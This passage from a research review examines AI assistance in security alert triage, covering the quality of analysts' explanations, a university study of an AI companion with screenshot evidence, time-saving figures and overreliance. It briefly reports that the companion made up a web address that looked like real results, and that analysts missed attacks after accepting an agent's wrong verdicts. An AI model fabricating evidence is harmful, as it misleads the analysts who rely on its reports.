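| Scheduled vulnerability scan (false) | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted developer traffic (false) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server (real) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check (false) | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi retransmissions (false) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, already quarantined (real) | 10 | 4 |

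The analysts were right in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. Calling every alarm false would have scored 67%.

The abstract says that 39% of the explanations gave the true cause. This matches 22 of the 57 explanations that came with a right verdict. Measured against all 60 right verdicts, including three with no explanation, the figure is 37%, and against all 72 decisions it is 31%. (The last column of the table adds up to 23, one more than the paper's total, which makes little difference.)

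Some of the rejected explanations only repeated the alarm's name, such as "Suspected Botnet", or stated that the security software had recognised a file as malicious, which would be true of any alert from that software. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted which analysts explained alarms well. Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of the organisation's machines.

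The analysts may have known more than they wrote. They had about five minutes per alarm and no reward for doing well. The researchers accepted an explanation only if it showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst. The reference answers were not entirely clear either. The paper lists the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true one, because that machine should never have produced such traffic.

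These results show that analysts' written reasons are a poor standard for judging a model's reasons. A rationale that correctly explained the developer traffic would have matched only one of the 12 analysts. A model trained on the analysts' reasons might learn to repeat the alarm's name. The analysts' verdicts would make better training labels than their reasons. A team that needs reference explanations should have people write them without time pressure and check them against incident records.

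If a model's rationale matches a good reference explanation, the rationale gives the alarm's true cause, but the match doesn't show that this cause led the model to its verdict. An imperfect model could do better than these analysts did in five minutes, but Moosmann and colleagues did not test one on the same alarms.

### How analysts use explanations in daily work

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025 about language models in security work. Many of the explanations people described were of evidence rather than a verdict. They gave a model raw logs or an obscure command, asked what it meant, and drew their own conclusions.

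Of the 325 posts that described a use, 139 concerned triage and incident response. Only five described systems that worked with minimal human involvement. Posters mostly praised speed (54 positive opinions, 10 negative) but almost always criticised reliability (3 positive, 55 negative). The researchers couldn't verify anyone's job, and people with strong views are probably more likely to post.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a 14-month study at one university's security centre. Two researchers worked there as junior analysts and built an AI companion that searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts the report an analyst needs to close an alert. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months, and six of them used it on the 108 alerts that the researchers examined.

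At first the companion described its findings only in words, and analysts used it on just three alerts in more than four weeks. They always put screenshots in their own reports and did not want to rely on the companion's text. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts later used it on 48% of the centre's alerts over four weeks. A redesigned report and growing familiarity probably contributed, but the researchers saw attitudes change soon after the screenshots appeared. The model could only write text, so analysts knew it had not made up the images.

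Analysts reused the companion's text, in whole or in part, for 91% of the alerts, but kept its verdict for only 67% and its recommendation for 69%. Measuring acceptance by how much of the text they copied would therefore overestimate how often they agreed with the AI.

Most of the disagreements came from alerts that the companion labelled uncertain. There were 40 of these, and analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a tunnelling service, which lets people reach their own machines from outside the network. The analysts knew that students at the university often used the service, a base rate the model lacked.

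Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to lean towards false alarms and people to make the final check. At the university, analysts making that check often deleted the companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report, doing so in 26 cases. Analysts who do this every day may start to ignore the stated uncertainty even when it matters.

The paper's counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody checked them independently. The study therefore doesn't show whether analysts accepted any incorrect benign verdicts, which was the main problem in Microsoft's trial.

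The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that an analyst caught a web address the companion had made up. The analyst found out only by asking where the address came from, because it looked just like the real results. This shows that at least one analyst was checking, but not how many errors went unnoticed.

### Time per alert

The median time from loading an alert into the companion to closing it was 11.5 minutes, including any interruptions. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts.

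| Analyst | Median with the companion | Analyst's own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The researchers put the time saving at 30% to 50%, but they compared measured times with estimates from memory, and the analysts could choose which alerts to give the companion. A5 reported saving 10 minutes per alert, but A5's times are compatible with no saving.

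In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed themselves on eight alerts from the same centre before other analysts had access to the AI. They handled each alert twice, once by hand and once with the AI, and report an average time saving of about 40%. The AI pass took 56% less time than the manual one when they worked by hand first, but only 4% less when they used the AI first.

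Looking only at the first pass on each alert, to exclude any advantage from having seen it before, the average time was 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the AI, a saving of 37%. This is evidence that the AI saves time, but each group had only four alerts and the researchers were testing their own tool.

The most dramatic claim, which nobody has verified, comes from a self-described senior analyst on Reddit, who wrote that average triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under 2. None of these time figures comes with a measure of accuracy, so analysts could be saving some of that time by checking less.

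### Stated preferences and measured effects

Several of the practitioners' views agree with the trials. The fear of overreliance has the strongest support. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts missed more attacks than analysts without AI. The wish for shorter displays fits the small ContextBuddy study, in which beginners did better with selected information than with all of it. Analysts' neglect of uncertainty fields fits Rajhans's small study, in which a confidence bar alone produced the lowest accuracy of four displays.

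Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues also give some support to the demand for evidence that is easy to check. People relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking much easier. The university's screenshots make it easier for an analyst to check that a lookup happened and what it returned, but they don't help with evidence that the companion never looked for.

Analysts ask to see the model's reasoning, but in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

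People can also be wrong about what helps them. In the exam-question study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more answers but judged them less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. A team that chooses the display its analysts find most helpful could lead them to accept more wrong verdicts.
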